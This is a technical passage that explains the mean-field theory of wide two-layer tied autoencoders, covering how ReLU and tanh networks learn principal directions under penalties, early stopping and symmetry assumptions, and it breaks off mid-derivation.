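$$V(\theta)+W(\theta;\rho)=-\mathbb E\big[\langle\kappa\theta,(I-A)x\rangle\,\sigma(\langle\kappa\theta,x\rangle)\big]+\lambda\|\theta\|^2 .$$

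Now suppose that the data distribution stays the same under $x\to-x$. The first factor changes sign with $x$, while $|\langle\kappa\theta,x\rangle|$ does not, so the even part of the ReLU averages to zero here too. Only a quadratic function of $\theta$ is left:

$$V(\theta)+W(\theta;\rho)=-\tfrac12\,\theta^\top(I-A)S\,\theta+\lambda\|\theta\|^2,\qquad S=R\,\mathrm{diag}(\Sigma_1^2,\dots,\Sigma_d^2)\,R^\top .$$

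The matrix $S$ is $d$ times the data covariance. The gradient of a quadratic is linear, so points at $\theta$ and $-\theta$ move with opposite velocities and remain opposite each other. The symmetry that made the output linear therefore persists throughout training.

Finally, let the initial weights be independent Gaussians with variance $r_0^2/d$ in every coordinate. No direction is special at the start, and $A$ is a multiple of the identity. From then on $A$ has the principal directions as its eigenvectors, and the weights along direction $i$ have variance $r_i^2/d$, where $r_i$ is the scale factor. A neuron's component $u$ along that direction obeys

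$$\frac{du}{dt}=\Big[\Sigma_i^2\Big(1-\frac{r_i^2}{2}\Big)-2\lambda\Big]u .$$

The bracket is the same for every neuron, so all the components along direction $i$ grow or shrink in proportion, and the scale factor with them:

$$\frac{dr_i}{dt}=r_i\Big(\Sigma_i^2-2\lambda-\tfrac12\Sigma_i^2r_i^2\Big).$$

This equation contains no other scale factor, so for the data with 60 strong and 140 weak directions, the two numbers that describe training evolve independently.

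### What each assumption contributes

The symmetry of the weights makes the output linear, and the symmetry of the data keeps it linear during training. The principal directions evolve independently because the initial weights are isotropic. If the initial weights favoured a direction oblique to the principal ones, $A$ would still follow a closed matrix equation, but its entries would influence one another. The scale factors $r_i$ depend only on the second moments of the initial weights, so weights drawn uniformly from a sphere would give the same $r_i$ as Gaussian weights with the same mean squared length.

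The same $r_i$ also solve the mean-field equation for any non-Gaussian distribution that is symmetric about zero and has the same covariance, because it exerts the same force on the neurons. Nguyen proved for Gaussian data that this solution is unique and that a finite network stays close to it. The cancellation argument does not show either result for other distributions.

Data with mean zero does not guarantee that the autoencoder learns a linear function. Suppose one-dimensional data has $x=2$ a third of the time and $x=-1$ otherwise, which gives mean 0 and variance 2. Neurons with positive weights respond only to the input 2, which contributes $4/3$ to the variance, and neurons with negative weights respond only to $-1$, which contributes $2/3$. The positive neurons therefore grow at twice the relative rate at first. With $\lambda=1/2$, the trained network outputs $0.625x$ for the positive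 input and $0.25x$ for the negative one, whereas symmetric data with the same variance would give $0.5x$ for both. Nguyen conjectured that such differences vanish in high dimension for many distributions with mean zero.

Nguyen's own derivation uses Stein's lemma. For a Gaussian vector $z$ with mean zero and covariance $Q$, a fixed vector $v$ and a suitably regular function $f$,

$$\mathbb E\big[z\,f(\langle v,z\rangle)\big]=\mathbb E\big[f'(\langle v,z\rangle)\big]\,Qv .$$

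Taking $z=\kappa\theta$, $v=x$ and $f=\sigma$ gives the output

$$\hat x=\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(\langle\kappa\theta,x\rangle)\big]\;R\,\mathrm{diag}(r_1^2,\dots,r_d^2)\,R^\top x .$$

The derivative of the ReLU is 1 for positive arguments and 0 for negative ones, so its average is $1/2$ for every nonzero input. Applying the lemma again, this time to the Gaussian data, gives the force. The cancellation argument works for any symmetric data, but only if the activation is the sum of a linear function and an even function. Stein's lemma also covers other activations, but it requires Gaussian vectors. For tanh, the average of $\sigma'$ depends on the length of the input, so the output is no longer linear.

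Hajjar and Chizat (2022), in *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks*, proved a general version of the cancellation for networks with a single output. Their ReLU neurons have no bias terms, each neuron has an input vector $b$ and a separate output weight $a$, and the inputs are uniform on a sphere. If the target function is odd, $f^*(-x)=-f^*(x)$, and the initial output weights are symmetric around zero, then gradient flow keeps the neuron distribution unchanged under $(a,b)\to(-a,-b)$. The network's function therefore stays odd, and any odd function computed by such a network is linear because $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)=z$. An autoencoder's target is $x$ itself, which is odd, and reversing both weights of a tied neuron amounts to $\theta\to-\theta$. Their theorems do not cover tied weights or vector outputs, but the mechanism is the same.

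The problem is harder when the target is even. For a target equal to the length of the input's projection onto a subspace, Hajjar and Chizat could reduce the dynamics only to a partial differential equation for the distribution of the neurons' angles to the subspace. They solved it numerically but could not prove that the neurons turn toward the subspace.

Symmetric data also limit what some classifiers learn. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) studies leaky ReLU networks, whose activation has a smaller but nonzero slope for negative inputs, trained on data in which every example $x$ has a counterpart $-x$ with the opposite label. If the data are linearly separable, gradient flow converges in direction to a solution with the largest possible margin, and this solution is a linear classifier.

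### The solution

The network multiplies the component of the input along direction $i$ by $g_i=r_i^2/2$, its gain. A gain of 1 means exact copying. With $\eta_i=\Sigma_i^2-2\lambda$, the gain obeys

$$\frac{dg_i}{dt}=2g_i\big(\eta_i-\Sigma_i^2g_i\big).$$

This is the logistic equation again. Its reciprocal $1/g_i$ satisfies the linear equation $\frac{d}{dt}(1/g_i)=-2\eta_i/g_i+2\Sigma_i^2$. For $\eta_i\ne0$ and a positive initial gain $g_0=r_0^2/2$, the solution is

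$$g_i(t)=\Big[\frac{\Sigma_i^2}{\eta_i}+\Big(\frac1{g_0}-\frac{\Sigma_i^2}{\eta_i}\Big)e^{-2\eta_it}\Big]^{-1},\qquad r_i(t)=\sqrt{2g_i(t)} .$$

The input has variance $\Sigma_i^2/d$ along direction $i$, and the network leaves a fraction $1-g_i$ of that component unreproduced. The reconstruction error is therefore

$$\frac1{2d}\sum_{i=1}^d\Sigma_i^2\Big(1-\frac{r_i(t)^2}{2}\Big)^2 .$$

Nguyen proved that, over any fixed training time, SGD follows these formulas with high probability if the network is wide enough and the steps are small enough. In simulations with 10,000 neurons, the measured errors and weight sizes matched the predicted curves.

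The one-dimensional linear network in the previous section obeys $dm/dt=4m(1-m)$. The ReLU version with variance 1 and no penalty obeys $dg/dt=2g(1-g)$. It learns half as fast because each neuron is active on only half of the inputs.

Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky (2026), in *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders*, obtained the same curve for tied linear networks. They proved that when the width far exceeds the data dimension, the gain on a direction with eigenvalue $\mu$ is

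$$a(t)=\frac{a_0}{a_0+(1-a_0)e^{-4\mu t}},$$

which is the ReLU solution without a penalty, up to the unit of time. They trained on a fixed set of inputs, so $\mu$ is an eigenvalue of the sample covariance. This shows what Nguyen's assumption of fresh samples leaves out. If there are half as many training inputs as coordinates, at least half of the eigenvalues are zero, and along those directions the gain never changes. The training error goes to zero, but with isotropic data and linearly independent training inputs, the error on new data only falls to half its initial value. The predictions of Golikov and colleagues agreed well with training runs on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, after they had rescaled the images to make all directions about equally strong.

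### Sigmoidal curves and the stationary point at zero

From a small start, each gain traces an S-shaped curve. It grows exponentially at first, at rate $2\eta_i$, and then levels off. The slow beginning comes from the way the weights enter. Suppose we could train the gains directly. The penalised loss, written as a function of them, is

$$L(g)=\frac1{2d}\sum_{i=1}^d\big[\Sigma_i^2(1-g_i)^2+4\lambda g_i\big],$$

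and gradient descent on it would approach the minimum exponentially with no initial delay. Training the weights instead gives

$$\frac{dg_i}{dt}=-2d\,g_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_i}.$$

The extra factor $g_i$ makes progress slow while the gain is small. Hajjar and Chizat found a similar relation for odd targets, where the linear predictor moves along the gradient of a convex loss, multiplied by a changing positive definite matrix. The predictor still converges exponentially if the inputs vary in every direction.

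If $r_0=0$, the factor $g_i$ stays zero and the network never learns, as in the one-dimensional example. For a direction with $\Sigma_i^2>2\lambda$, this stationary point is unstable, so $g_i$ eventually grows from any positive $r_0$, however small. The time to reach a given gain increases with the logarithm of $1/r_0$, so learning takes a long time when $r_0$ is tiny.

Without a penalty, the ratio $g_i/(1-g_i)$ grows by a factor of $e^{2\Sigma_i^2t}$ by time $t$. The simulation uses $d=200$ and $r_0=0.2$, so the initial gain is 0.02. A strong direction with $\Sigma_i^2=1.3$ reaches a gain of one half at $t\approx1.5$, which is about 150 steps at the step size of 0.01. A weak direction with $\Sigma_i^2=0.1$ reaches it at $t\approx19.5$, or about 1,950 steps. The reconstruction error therefore falls in two separate drops.

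Networks with few neurons learn the principal directions in a similar order. *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (2022) reports that an autoencoder with three sigmoidal neurons learns them one at a time, and that the error plateaus between one direction and the next if the eigenvalues are far enough apart.

### Where training ends

When $\lambda=0$ and $r_0>0$, every $r_i$ tends to $\sqrt2$ and every gain to 1, so $A$ tends to the identity matrix. Since the output is $Ax$ for every input $x$, the network learns the identity on all inputs, not just on the data.

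With $\lambda>0$ the outcome depends on whether a direction carries enough variance:

$$g_i\to\begin{cases}1-\dfrac{2\lambda}{\Sigma_i^2} & \text{if }\Sigma_i^2>2\lambda,\\[2mm]0 & \text{if }\Sigma_i^2\le2\lambda.\end{cases}$$

Directions below the threshold disappear from the output, and the network reproduces the others at reduced size. Exactly at the threshold, the equation is $dr_i/dt=-\frac12\Sigma_i^2r_i^3$, with solution $r_i^2=r_0^2/(1+r_0^2\Sigma_i^2t)$, so the scale factor $r_i$ also goes to zero, but more slowly than an exponential. Nguyen mistakenly states that $r_i$ stays at $r_0$ in this case.

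Minimising the loss directly gives the same gains. The derivative of $L(g)$ with respect to $g_i$ is zero when $\Sigma_i^2(1-g_i)=2\lambda$, so $g_i=1-2\lambda/\Sigma_i^2$. If this value is negative, the loss is minimised at $g_i=0$, the smallest allowed gain.

No other map achieves a lower penalised loss than the best of the linear maps considered in this calculation, which act separately on the principal directions. Mixing any neuron distribution in equal parts with its mirror image under $\theta\to-\theta$ gives a network that computes the odd part of the original output. For symmetric data, the even part is uncorrelated with both the target and the odd part, so removing it cannot increase the error, and the penalty stays the same. Hajjar and Chizat use this step to show that a linear predictor is optimal for odd targets. Among linear maps, the off-diagonal entries of $A$ in the principal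 basis add to the error without reducing the penalty. Training from a nonzero Gaussian start therefore ends at the global minimum of the penalised loss.

Principal component analysis assigns each direction a gain of either 1 or 0. The penalised network has a similar cutoff, but it also shrinks the components it keeps. If $\lambda=0.4$, a direction with $\Sigma_i^2=1.5$ ends with a gain of only 0.47. A gain of 0.9 requires $\Sigma_i^2=8$, ten times the threshold.

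The shrinkage comes from the penalty and also occurs in linear networks. Kunin and colleagues found that penalising the squared weights of both layers makes the encoder and the transposed decoder of an untied linear autoencoder converge. Once the two are equal, minimising the penalised loss gives a gain of $1-\lambda/\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is a singular value of the data matrix. One of their experiments used singular values from 1 to 20, $\lambda=10$ and ten hidden units, for which the formula gives a gain of 0.975 in the strongest direction and 0.917 in the tenth.

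A bottleneck selects directions without shrinking them. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) analyses the tied linear case without a penalty. If the weight vectors start out orthonormal, gradient flow keeps them orthonormal, and from almost every such start they converge to the principal subspace, so the output becomes the exact PCA projection. Because the number of units is limited, whether a direction is kept depends on the variances of the other directions as well as its own. In the wide ReLU network, it depends only on the direction's own variance and on $\lambda$.

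### Early stopping

Strong directions are learned first, so stopping early can also select them. In the unregularised simulation with $d=200$, Nguyen suggests stopping after 500 steps, at $t=5$. At that point, the formulas give a gain of 0.9999 on the strong directions and 0.05 on the weak ones. Eliminating the weak directions with a penalty would require $2\lambda\ge0.1$, which would limit the gain on the strong ones to 0.92.

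How sharply early stopping separates two directions depends on the initial weights. Write $\ell=\ln\frac{1-g_0}{g_0}$, where $g_0$ is again the initial gain. Without a penalty, the gain at time $t$ is above 0.9 when $2\Sigma_i^2t>\ell+\ln9$, and below 0.1 when $2\Sigma_i^2t<\ell-\ln9$. For one stopping time to satisfy the first condition for one direction and the second for another, their eigenvalues must differ by a factor of more than

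$$\frac{\ell+\ln9}{\ell-\ln9}.$$

This factor is 3.6 for $r_0=0.2$ and 1.7 for $r_0=0.02$. With a penalty and training run to the end, the same pair of gains requires a factor of 9 for any $\lambda$, but the penalty completely removes the directions below its threshold.

The method fails when $r_0$ is large. At $r_0=\sqrt2$, the unregularised network is already the identity, and its mean-field limit does not change during training. At larger $r_0$, all gains start above 1 and fall toward 1, so no stopping time suppresses the weak directions.

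### When reconstruction improves and then worsens

With a penalty, training lowers the penalised loss but not necessarily the reconstruction error. One of Nguyen's simulations has $d=500$, with 50 directions at $\Sigma_i^2=1.5$ and 450 at 0.1. The penalty is $\lambda=0.4$, the step size is 0.005, and the weights start large, at $r_0=2.2$. The initial gain is then 2.42, so the untrained network returns its input at more than twice its size. The formulas give the following course:

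| Time $t$ | SGD steps | Gain, strong directions | Gain, weak directions | Reconstruction error | Penalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.42 | 2.42 | 0.242 | 2.178 |
| 0.43 | 86 | 0.84 | 1.15 | 0.003 | 0.895 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.026 | 0.413 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.055 | 0.174 |
| Limit | | 0.47 | 0 | 0.066 | 0.104 |

The error drops at first because the gains come down toward 1. The strong directions pass 1 at $t\approx0.30$ and the weak ones at $t\approx0.51$, and the error is lowest in between. It then rises as the penalty pushes all the gains below 1. When the error is lowest, the network has not selected any directions, and the weak ones even have larger gains than the strong ones. By the end, the network has removed the weak directions, and the error is more than twenty times its minimum. PCA with 50 directions would have an error of 0.045 on these data,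 and the remaining 0.021 of the final error comes from shrinking the strong directions.

The weak directions settle more slowly, covering 90% of the distance to their final gain by $t\approx1.46$, compared with $t\approx0.72$ for the strong directions. In the figure caption, Nguyen attributes this to a smaller value of $|\Sigma_i^2-2\lambda|$, but this is 0.7 for both groups, since $1.5-0.8=0.7$ and $0.1-0.8=-0.7$. Close to their limits, the two gains converge at the same exponential rate.

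The difference arises earlier, from the quadratic term $\Sigma_i^2g_i$ in the equation for the gain. At the start this term is 3.63 for a strong direction and 0.24 for a weak one, so the gain falls at a rate of 14.2 along the strong direction and 4.6 along the weak one. An output that is too large causes a large error along a strong direction, and this error pushes the gain down. Along a weak direction the same excess causes little error, and most of the decrease in the gain comes from the penalty.

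The caption's explanation does hold for a companion simulation on the same data with $\lambda=0.65$ and $r_0=0.3$. There $|\eta_i|$ is 0.2 for the strong directions and 1.2 for the weak ones, and the two phases come in the opposite order. The weak directions vanish first, which raises the error from 0.109 to 0.111. Then the strong ones grow to their final gain of 0.13, and the error falls to 0.101. Outputting zero would give an error of 0.12, so with this penalty the network reproduces very little of its input.

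### Whether this is representation learning

By the end of training, the unregularised network has learned to copy its input but has not learned a new representation. Each neuron's component along direction $i$ equals its initial component times $r_i/r_0$, and all the $r_i$ tend to the same value. Every weight vector therefore ends up as its initial vector multiplied by $\sqrt2/r_0$, which is about 7 in the simulation with $r_0=0.2$. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so the hidden activities are also the initial random activities multiplied by 7. For another task where the activities can be rescaled, those of the untrained network would work equally well.

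In this case, the neurons move a long way without lining up with any particular direction. This also qualifies a common description of mean-field learning, in which Huang and Deng associate genuine feature learning with neurons that move substantially and line up with the directions that matter for the task.

The hidden code changes during training. For Gaussian weights, the average product of the activities that two inputs $x$ and $x'$ evoke depends only on the rescaled vectors $\mathrm{diag}(r_1,\dots,r_d)R^\top x$ and $\mathrm{diag}(r_1,\dots,r_d)R^\top x'$. The scale factors thus determine how much each direction counts in a comparison of two codes. At the suggested stopping time of 500 steps, the strong directions count 4.4 times as much as the weak ones, relative to the untrained network. If the penalty is above the threshold for the weak directions, two inputs that differ only along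 these directions end up with the same code. The code is a learned representation in the sense that the statistics of the data determine which properties of the input it keeps and which it discards. Individual neurons still do not correspond to individual principal directions, because each neuron remains a random mixture of all the directions that survive.

PCA finds the same subspace much more easily. A better training method than gradient descent would not find a nonlinear solution, because the mirror-image argument shows that on symmetric data no distribution of tied ReLU neurons achieves a lower penalised loss than a linear map. The analysis adds to PCA by describing the order in which a nonlinear network learns the directions, and how the initial weights, the penalty and the stopping time affect the result.

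The linearity is still surprising. Nguyen recalls an influential 2010 argument that tied weights should discourage an autoencoder from operating in the linear range of its activation, because the reconstruction would suffer. Each neuron in the ReLU network does operate on both sides of the kink, and only the sum over neurons is linear.

Other nonlinear autoencoders can learn more than the covariance. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* analyses a single neuron with a fixed-length weight vector, trained on data with a hidden direction that PCA misses. It derives which activations and dependencies among the latent variables allow the weight vector to align with that direction. The wide ReLU network cannot learn such a direction when the data are symmetric, because its equations depend on the data only through the principal directions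 and their variances.

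## Bounded activations: coupled equations for random radii

The ReLU network reduced to one equation per principal direction because its activation is a linear function plus an even one. The hyperbolic tangent does not have this form. Because it levels off, doubling a neuron's weights less than doubles its response, and neurons with weight vectors of different lengths grow at different relative rates. The equations for the second moments therefore no longer close, but the problem still simplifies if the data are rotationally symmetric.

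### Two radii per neuron

*From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* (2023) extends the earlier remark about rotations to any linear transformation, for networks with a single output, provided the target function has the same symmetry. An autoencoder's target is its input, so the target rotates with the data. A rotation therefore doesn't change the squared error, and the rule also holds for autoencoders.

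To have enough rotations available, Nguyen assumes Gaussian data whose covariance has only two distinct eigenvalues:

$$\mathbb E[xx^\top]=\frac1d\,\mathrm{diag}(\underbrace{\Sigma_1^2,\dots,\Sigma_1^2}_{d_1},\underbrace{\Sigma_2^2,\dots,\Sigma_2^2}_{d_2}),\qquad d_1=\alpha_1d,\quad d_2=\alpha_2d,\quad \alpha_1+\alpha_2=1 .$$

The subscripts now number the two blocks of coordinates. Rotating the coordinates within a block changes neither the data distribution nor the initial weights, which are again independent Gaussians with variance $r_0^2/d$. Write $x_{[j]}$ for the part of an input in block $j$, and split each neuron in the same way:

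$$\theta=(r_1\omega_1,\;r_2\omega_2),$$

where $\omega_j$ is a unit vector in block $j$ and the radius $r_j\ge0$ is the length of that part of the weight vector. (In the previous section $r_i$ was a scale factor common to all neurons. Here each neuron has its own $r_1$ and $r_2$.)

By symmetry, $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ remain uniform on their spheres and independent of the radii. The potential $V+W$ has the same symmetry, so it depends on $\theta$ only through $r_1$ and $r_2$, and its gradient within each block is parallel to $\omega_j$. Training therefore changes the radii $r_1$ and $r_2$ of each neuron but not the directions $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$.

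For ReLU networks, Hajjar and Chizat could instead eliminate the lengths because the ReLU is homogeneous. They counted a neuron's length as extra mass and followed only its direction. With tanh, the length must stay because it determines how far the neuron goes into the flat part of the activation.

### Nguyen's equations for the radii

Take an input whose two parts have lengths $\chi_1$ and $\chi_2$. Averaging over the directions of the neurons leads to two functions,

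$$q_j(a,b)=\mathbb E_\omega\big[\kappa\,\omega_{j1}\,\sigma(\kappa a\,\omega_{11}+\kappa b\,\omega_{21})\big],\qquad j=1,2,$$

where $\omega_{j1}$ is the first coordinate of $\omega_j$. In block $j$ the network's output points along $x_{[j]}$. Its length minus the correct length is

$$\Delta_j(\chi,\rho^r_t)=\int r_j\,q_j(\chi_1r_1,\chi_2r_2)\,\rho^r_t(dr_1,dr_2)-\chi_j ,$$

where $\rho^r_t$ is the joint distribution of the two radii over all neurons. Nguyen's Theorem 15 states that the radii of each neuron obey

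$$\frac{dr_1}{dt}=-\mathbb E_\chi\big[\Delta_1\,(q_1+\chi_1r_1\,\partial_1q_1)+\Delta_2\,\chi_1r_2\,\partial_1q_2\big]-2\lambda r_1,\qquad \rho^r_t=\mathrm{Law}(r_1,r_2),$$

and the same equation with the roles of the blocks exchanged. The functions $q_1$ and $q_2$ take the arguments $(\chi_1r_1,\chi_2r_2)$. The right-hand side is the downhill slope of $V+W$ in the direction of $r_1$. An error in block 2 acts on $r_1$ through the term with $\Delta_2$, because both parts of the weight vector feed the same activation.

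The starting radii are random, with $r_j(0)=r_0Z_j/\sqrt d$, where $Z_j$ is the length of a standard Gaussian vector with $d_j$ coordinates. The input lengths $\chi_j$ are $\Sigma_j/\sqrt d$ times independent copies of the $Z_j$.

Nguyen proved that these equations have a unique solution for all time. Over any fixed training time, if the network is wide enough and the steps are small enough, the reconstruction error stays close to $\frac12\mathbb E_\chi[\Delta_1^2+\Delta_2^2]$ with high probability. The activation must be bounded and smooth, like tanh, and each block must have more than 16 coordinates.

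The theorem also compares the average of any Lipschitz function over the actual neurons with its average over the limiting distribution. Closeness of these averages is a weaker property than approximate symmetry of the neurons themselves. *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (2023) uses a similar reduction for networks that learn a function of one hidden direction, and remarks that any network of polynomial width is very far from rotationally invariant.

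### When the distribution shrinks to a point

The equations describe a distribution over a quarter-plane, which is much simpler than a distribution over $d$-dimensional space but cannot be reduced to a pair of numbers. A neuron's radii at time $t$ are a deterministic, nonlinear function of its two starting radii. The errors $\Delta_j$ depend on averages of $r_jq_j(\chi_1r_1,\chi_2r_2)$ for every possible pair of input lengths, and no finite set of moments determines all of these averages.

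In high dimension the starting radii hardly vary: the relative spread of $r_j(0)$ is about $1/\sqrt{2d_j}$, which is 9% for a block of 60 coordinates and 6% for one of 140. Nguyen's bounds on the slopes of the equations do not depend on $d$, so over a fixed training time the spread can grow only by a factor independent of $d$. Therefore, as $d$ grows with the blocks in fixed proportion, the distribution of the radii shrinks to a moving point, which two deterministic ODEs are enough to describe. Nguyen used this approximation to compute the predictions for the tanh simulations.

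Giving all neurons the same two starting radii would remove the randomness, because the neurons would then share the same two radii at all later times. *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks* (2023) has a case of this kind, in which the first-layer neurons are always uniformly distributed on a single sphere and one number describes their whole distribution.

Rotation symmetry alone does not guarantee that all neurons have the same radius. In the task with two Gaussian clouds, Mei and colleagues found that for some separations the best symmetric distribution has all neurons at one radius. Above a threshold separation, assuming a single radius gives the wrong minimum.

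### How the blocks influence each other

The two deterministic equations are easier to read in terms of $c_j=r_j^2/\alpha_j$, which is the square of the previous section's scale factor. In high dimension a neuron's input $\langle\kappa\theta,x\rangle$ is approximately Gaussian across neurons, with standard deviation $s$, and Stein's lemma gives the output

$$\hat x_{[j]}=\gamma(s)\,c_j\,x_{[j]},\qquad \gamma(s)=\mathbb E_{z\sim N(0,1)}[\sigma'(sz)],\qquad s^2=c_1\|x_{[1]}\|^2+c_2\|x_{[2]}\|^2 .$$

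The gain factor $\gamma_x=\gamma(s)$ is the average slope of the activation at the points where the neurons operate for this input. For typical data, $s^2=\alpha_1\Sigma_1^2c_1+\alpha_2\Sigma_2^2c_2$. With $g_j=\gamma(s)c_j$ for the gain in block $j$, Nguyen's high-dimensional equations become

$$\frac{dc_j}{dt}=4c_j\Big\{\Sigma_j^2\Big[\gamma(s)(1-g_j)+\frac{\gamma'(s)}{2s}\sum_{k=1}^2\alpha_k\Sigma_k^2c_k(1-g_k)\Big]-\lambda\Big\}.$$

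For the ReLU, $\gamma$ is always $\frac12$, so $\gamma'$ is zero and the equations reduce to the independent ones. For tanh, $\gamma$ falls from 1 toward 0 as $s$ grows, and both blocks contribute to $s$.

Nguyen simulated a tanh network with $d=200$, blocks of 60 and 140 coordinates, $\Sigma_1^2=1.3$, $\Sigma_2^2=0.2$ and $N=10{,}000$. Without a penalty and with $r_0=0.2$, the reconstruction error goes to nearly zero, and the network learns the strong block first. $c_1$ rises in two stages instead of following a simple S-curve. According to the equations, while the weak block is negligible, the strong block reaches a gain of 1 at $c_1\approx1.41$, so $c_1$ levels off near this value. As the weak block grows, it pushes the neurons further into saturation and lowers $\gamma$. The strong block's weights then have to grow again to keep their gain, and both $c_1$ and $c_2$ end at about 1.56.

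The strong block also slows down the weak one. When all the weights are tiny, $c_2$ grows at the relative rate $4\Sigma_2^2=0.8$, but this rate falls to $4\Sigma_2^2\gamma(s)\approx0.57$ once the network has learned the strong block.

With a penalty, this coupling can determine whether a block survives. A second simulation used the same data with $\lambda=0.2$ and $r_0=2.5$, so $\lambda$ equals $\Sigma_2^2$. Since tanh has $\gamma(0)=1$, the weak block alone would be exactly at the threshold where its weights stop decaying exponentially. The strong block keeps $\gamma(s)$ below 1, which puts the weak block below the threshold. In the ReLU network, one block could not affect another in this way.

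Nguyen took the final state of the unpenalised network from the simulation, but the high-dimensional equations also determine it. If both brackets are zero, $1-g_1$ and $1-g_2$ must have the same value $u$, and this value satisfies

$$u\Big(\gamma(s)+\tfrac12s\gamma'(s)\Big)=0 .$$

By integration by parts, the factor in parentheses equals $\frac12\mathbb E[(1+z^2)\sigma'(sz)]$, which is positive for any increasing activation. So $u=0$ and both gains are 1. The stationary points at which one or both blocks have zero weights are unstable. Under the deterministic equations, any positive start therefore leads to a network that copies typical inputs exactly, with $c_1=c_2$.

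### Copying at one norm only

After this training, $c_1=c_2=c$, and the network's response to an arbitrary input is

$$\hat x=c\,\gamma\big(\sqrt c\,\|x\|\big)\,x .$$

The output always has the right direction, but its length is correct only if $c\,\gamma(\sqrt c\,\|x\|)=1$. For tanh this holds at one norm, the norm of the training data. In high dimension nearly all the training inputs have almost the same norm, given by

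$$\|x\|^2\approx\alpha_1\Sigma_1^2+\alpha_2\Sigma_2^2=0.3\cdot1.3+0.7\cdot0.2=0.53 .$$

(Nguyen's text gives this expression as the norm, but it is the squared norm.) Training never penalises the network's behaviour at other norms.

The activation $\sigma(a)=\mathrm{erf}(a/\sqrt2)$, an S-shaped curve much like tanh, allows an exact calculation. Its derivative is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,e^{-a^2/2}$, so

$$\gamma(s)=\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac1{\sqrt{1+s^2}} .$$

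Suppose the training inputs have norm 1. Exact copying then requires $c\sqrt{2/\pi}=\sqrt{1+c}$, or $c^2-\frac\pi2c-\frac\pi2=0$, whose positive solution is $c\approx2.26$. With this $c$, the gain at norm $n$ is $\sqrt{(1+c)/(1+cn^2)}$:

| Norm of the input | Gain | Norm of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.18 |

Outputs for short inputs are too long because the neurons operate near zero, where the activation is steepest. Long inputs saturate the neurons, so the output norm cannot exceed $\sqrt{2c/\pi}\approx1.20$, however long the input is. With fixed weights, a bounded activation gives a bounded output, so no bounded activation can produce the identity on the whole space.

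Nguyen tested the trained tanh network on two other Gaussian distributions. In the first, the variances were 2 and 1.5, which makes the typical squared norm 1.65, and the error did not go to zero. The formulas above give a gain of 0.68 and a final error of about 0.084. In the second, the variances were 0.6 and 0.5. The strong variance was less than half its training value and the weak one was 2.5 times its training value, but the typical squared norm was again 0.53, and the error went to zero.

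Even on the training distribution, copying is slightly inexact in finite dimension. At $d=200$ the input norms vary by about 7%, which changes the gain by about 4% and leaves an error of roughly 0.0004.

An unpenalised tanh network thus learns almost as little about the data as the ReLU network. It depends on the average variance of the inputs, which sets their norm, but retains no information about which directions had high variance.

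### Activations that give the same dynamics

The activation enters the equations only through $q_1$ and $q_2$. Adding an even function to $\sigma$ does not change them, because its contribution cancels between the neurons $\theta$ and $-\theta$, as the even part of the ReLU did. The limiting equations, the error and the distribution of the radii therefore stay the same. This holds in any dimension, as long as the data have the block symmetry.

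In high dimension, Nguyen calls two activations equivalent if $\mathbb E[\sigma'(sz)]$ is the same for both at every $s$. For reasonably regular activations, this holds exactly when they differ by an even function, because these averages determine the even part of $\sigma'$. The ReLU is equivalent to the linear activation $a/2$.

Nguyen checked the prediction with two modified versions of tanh, $\tanh(u)-0.5$ and

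$$\tanh(u)+e^{-(u-1)^2}+e^{-(u+1)^2}.$$

The second is no longer monotone. In both training settings described above, the error curves of the modified networks matched the prediction for plain tanh. In a finite network, the even part cancels only approximately and adds some noise to the output.

If the activation is even, such as $|a|$ or $a^2$, the symmetric initialization and tied weights make everything cancel, so $q_1=q_2=0$ and the output is zero for every input. The equations for the radii reduce to $dr_j/dt=-2\lambda r_j$, so the weights decay if there is a penalty and stay fixed otherwise. For a bounded even activation, Theorem 15 implies that a wide enough network stays close to this behaviour over any fixed training time.

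### Covariances with more than two eigenvalues

The theorem covers two blocks, each with a fixed share of the coordinates. Nguyen writes that the analysis could extend to more blocks and to non-diagonal covariances, but gives no proof. More blocks would mean more radii per neuron. Non-diagonal covariances would only require rotating the coordinates, since the initial weights favour no direction.

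If all $d$ eigenvalues differ, each block has a single coordinate, and the only rotations left are sign changes. A neuron then has $d$ radii, the absolute values of its components, so the symmetry no longer lowers the dimension. The equation for $c_j$ still suggests keeping a separate $c_i$ for each principal direction and letting $s^2$ be the average of $\Sigma_i^2c_i$ over all of them. This requires $s$ to be nearly the same for all neurons, which is plausible only if many directions contribute to it. When a few directions carry most of the variance, as in many real data sets, a neuron's input depends mainly on a few of its components, and these vary widely from neuron to neuron.

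Nguyen used the ReLU for the experiments on real images because the ReLU theorem allows an almost arbitrary set of eigenvalues. Sigmoidal autoencoders with only a few neurons also lead to coupled ODEs, but through a different limit.

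## How many neurons the approximation needs

Nguyen's theorems for the ReLU and for bounded activations guarantee that a finite network follows its mean-field limit if it is wide enough. To find out how wide it must be, we have to compare its $N$ interacting neurons with the idealised neurons of the limit.

### Pairing real neurons with ideal ones

Write $F(\theta;\rho)=-\nabla[V(\theta)+W(\theta;\rho)]$ for the velocity of a neuron at $\theta$ when the neurons have distribution $\rho$. Leave aside finite steps and random inputs for the moment. Each real neuron then follows the first of these equations, and we give it an ideal partner that follows the second:

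$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=F(\theta_i;\hat\rho_N),\qquad \frac{d\bar\theta_i}{dt}=F(\bar\theta_i;\rho_t),\qquad \bar\theta_i(0)=\theta_i(0).$$

Probabilists call such a pairing a coupling. The partners start at the same point, but the ideal neuron responds to the fixed path $\rho_t$ and not to the other neurons. The $N$ ideal neurons therefore stay independent, each with distribution $\rho_t$. Let $\bar\rho_N$ be their empirical distribution. The velocities of two partners differ by

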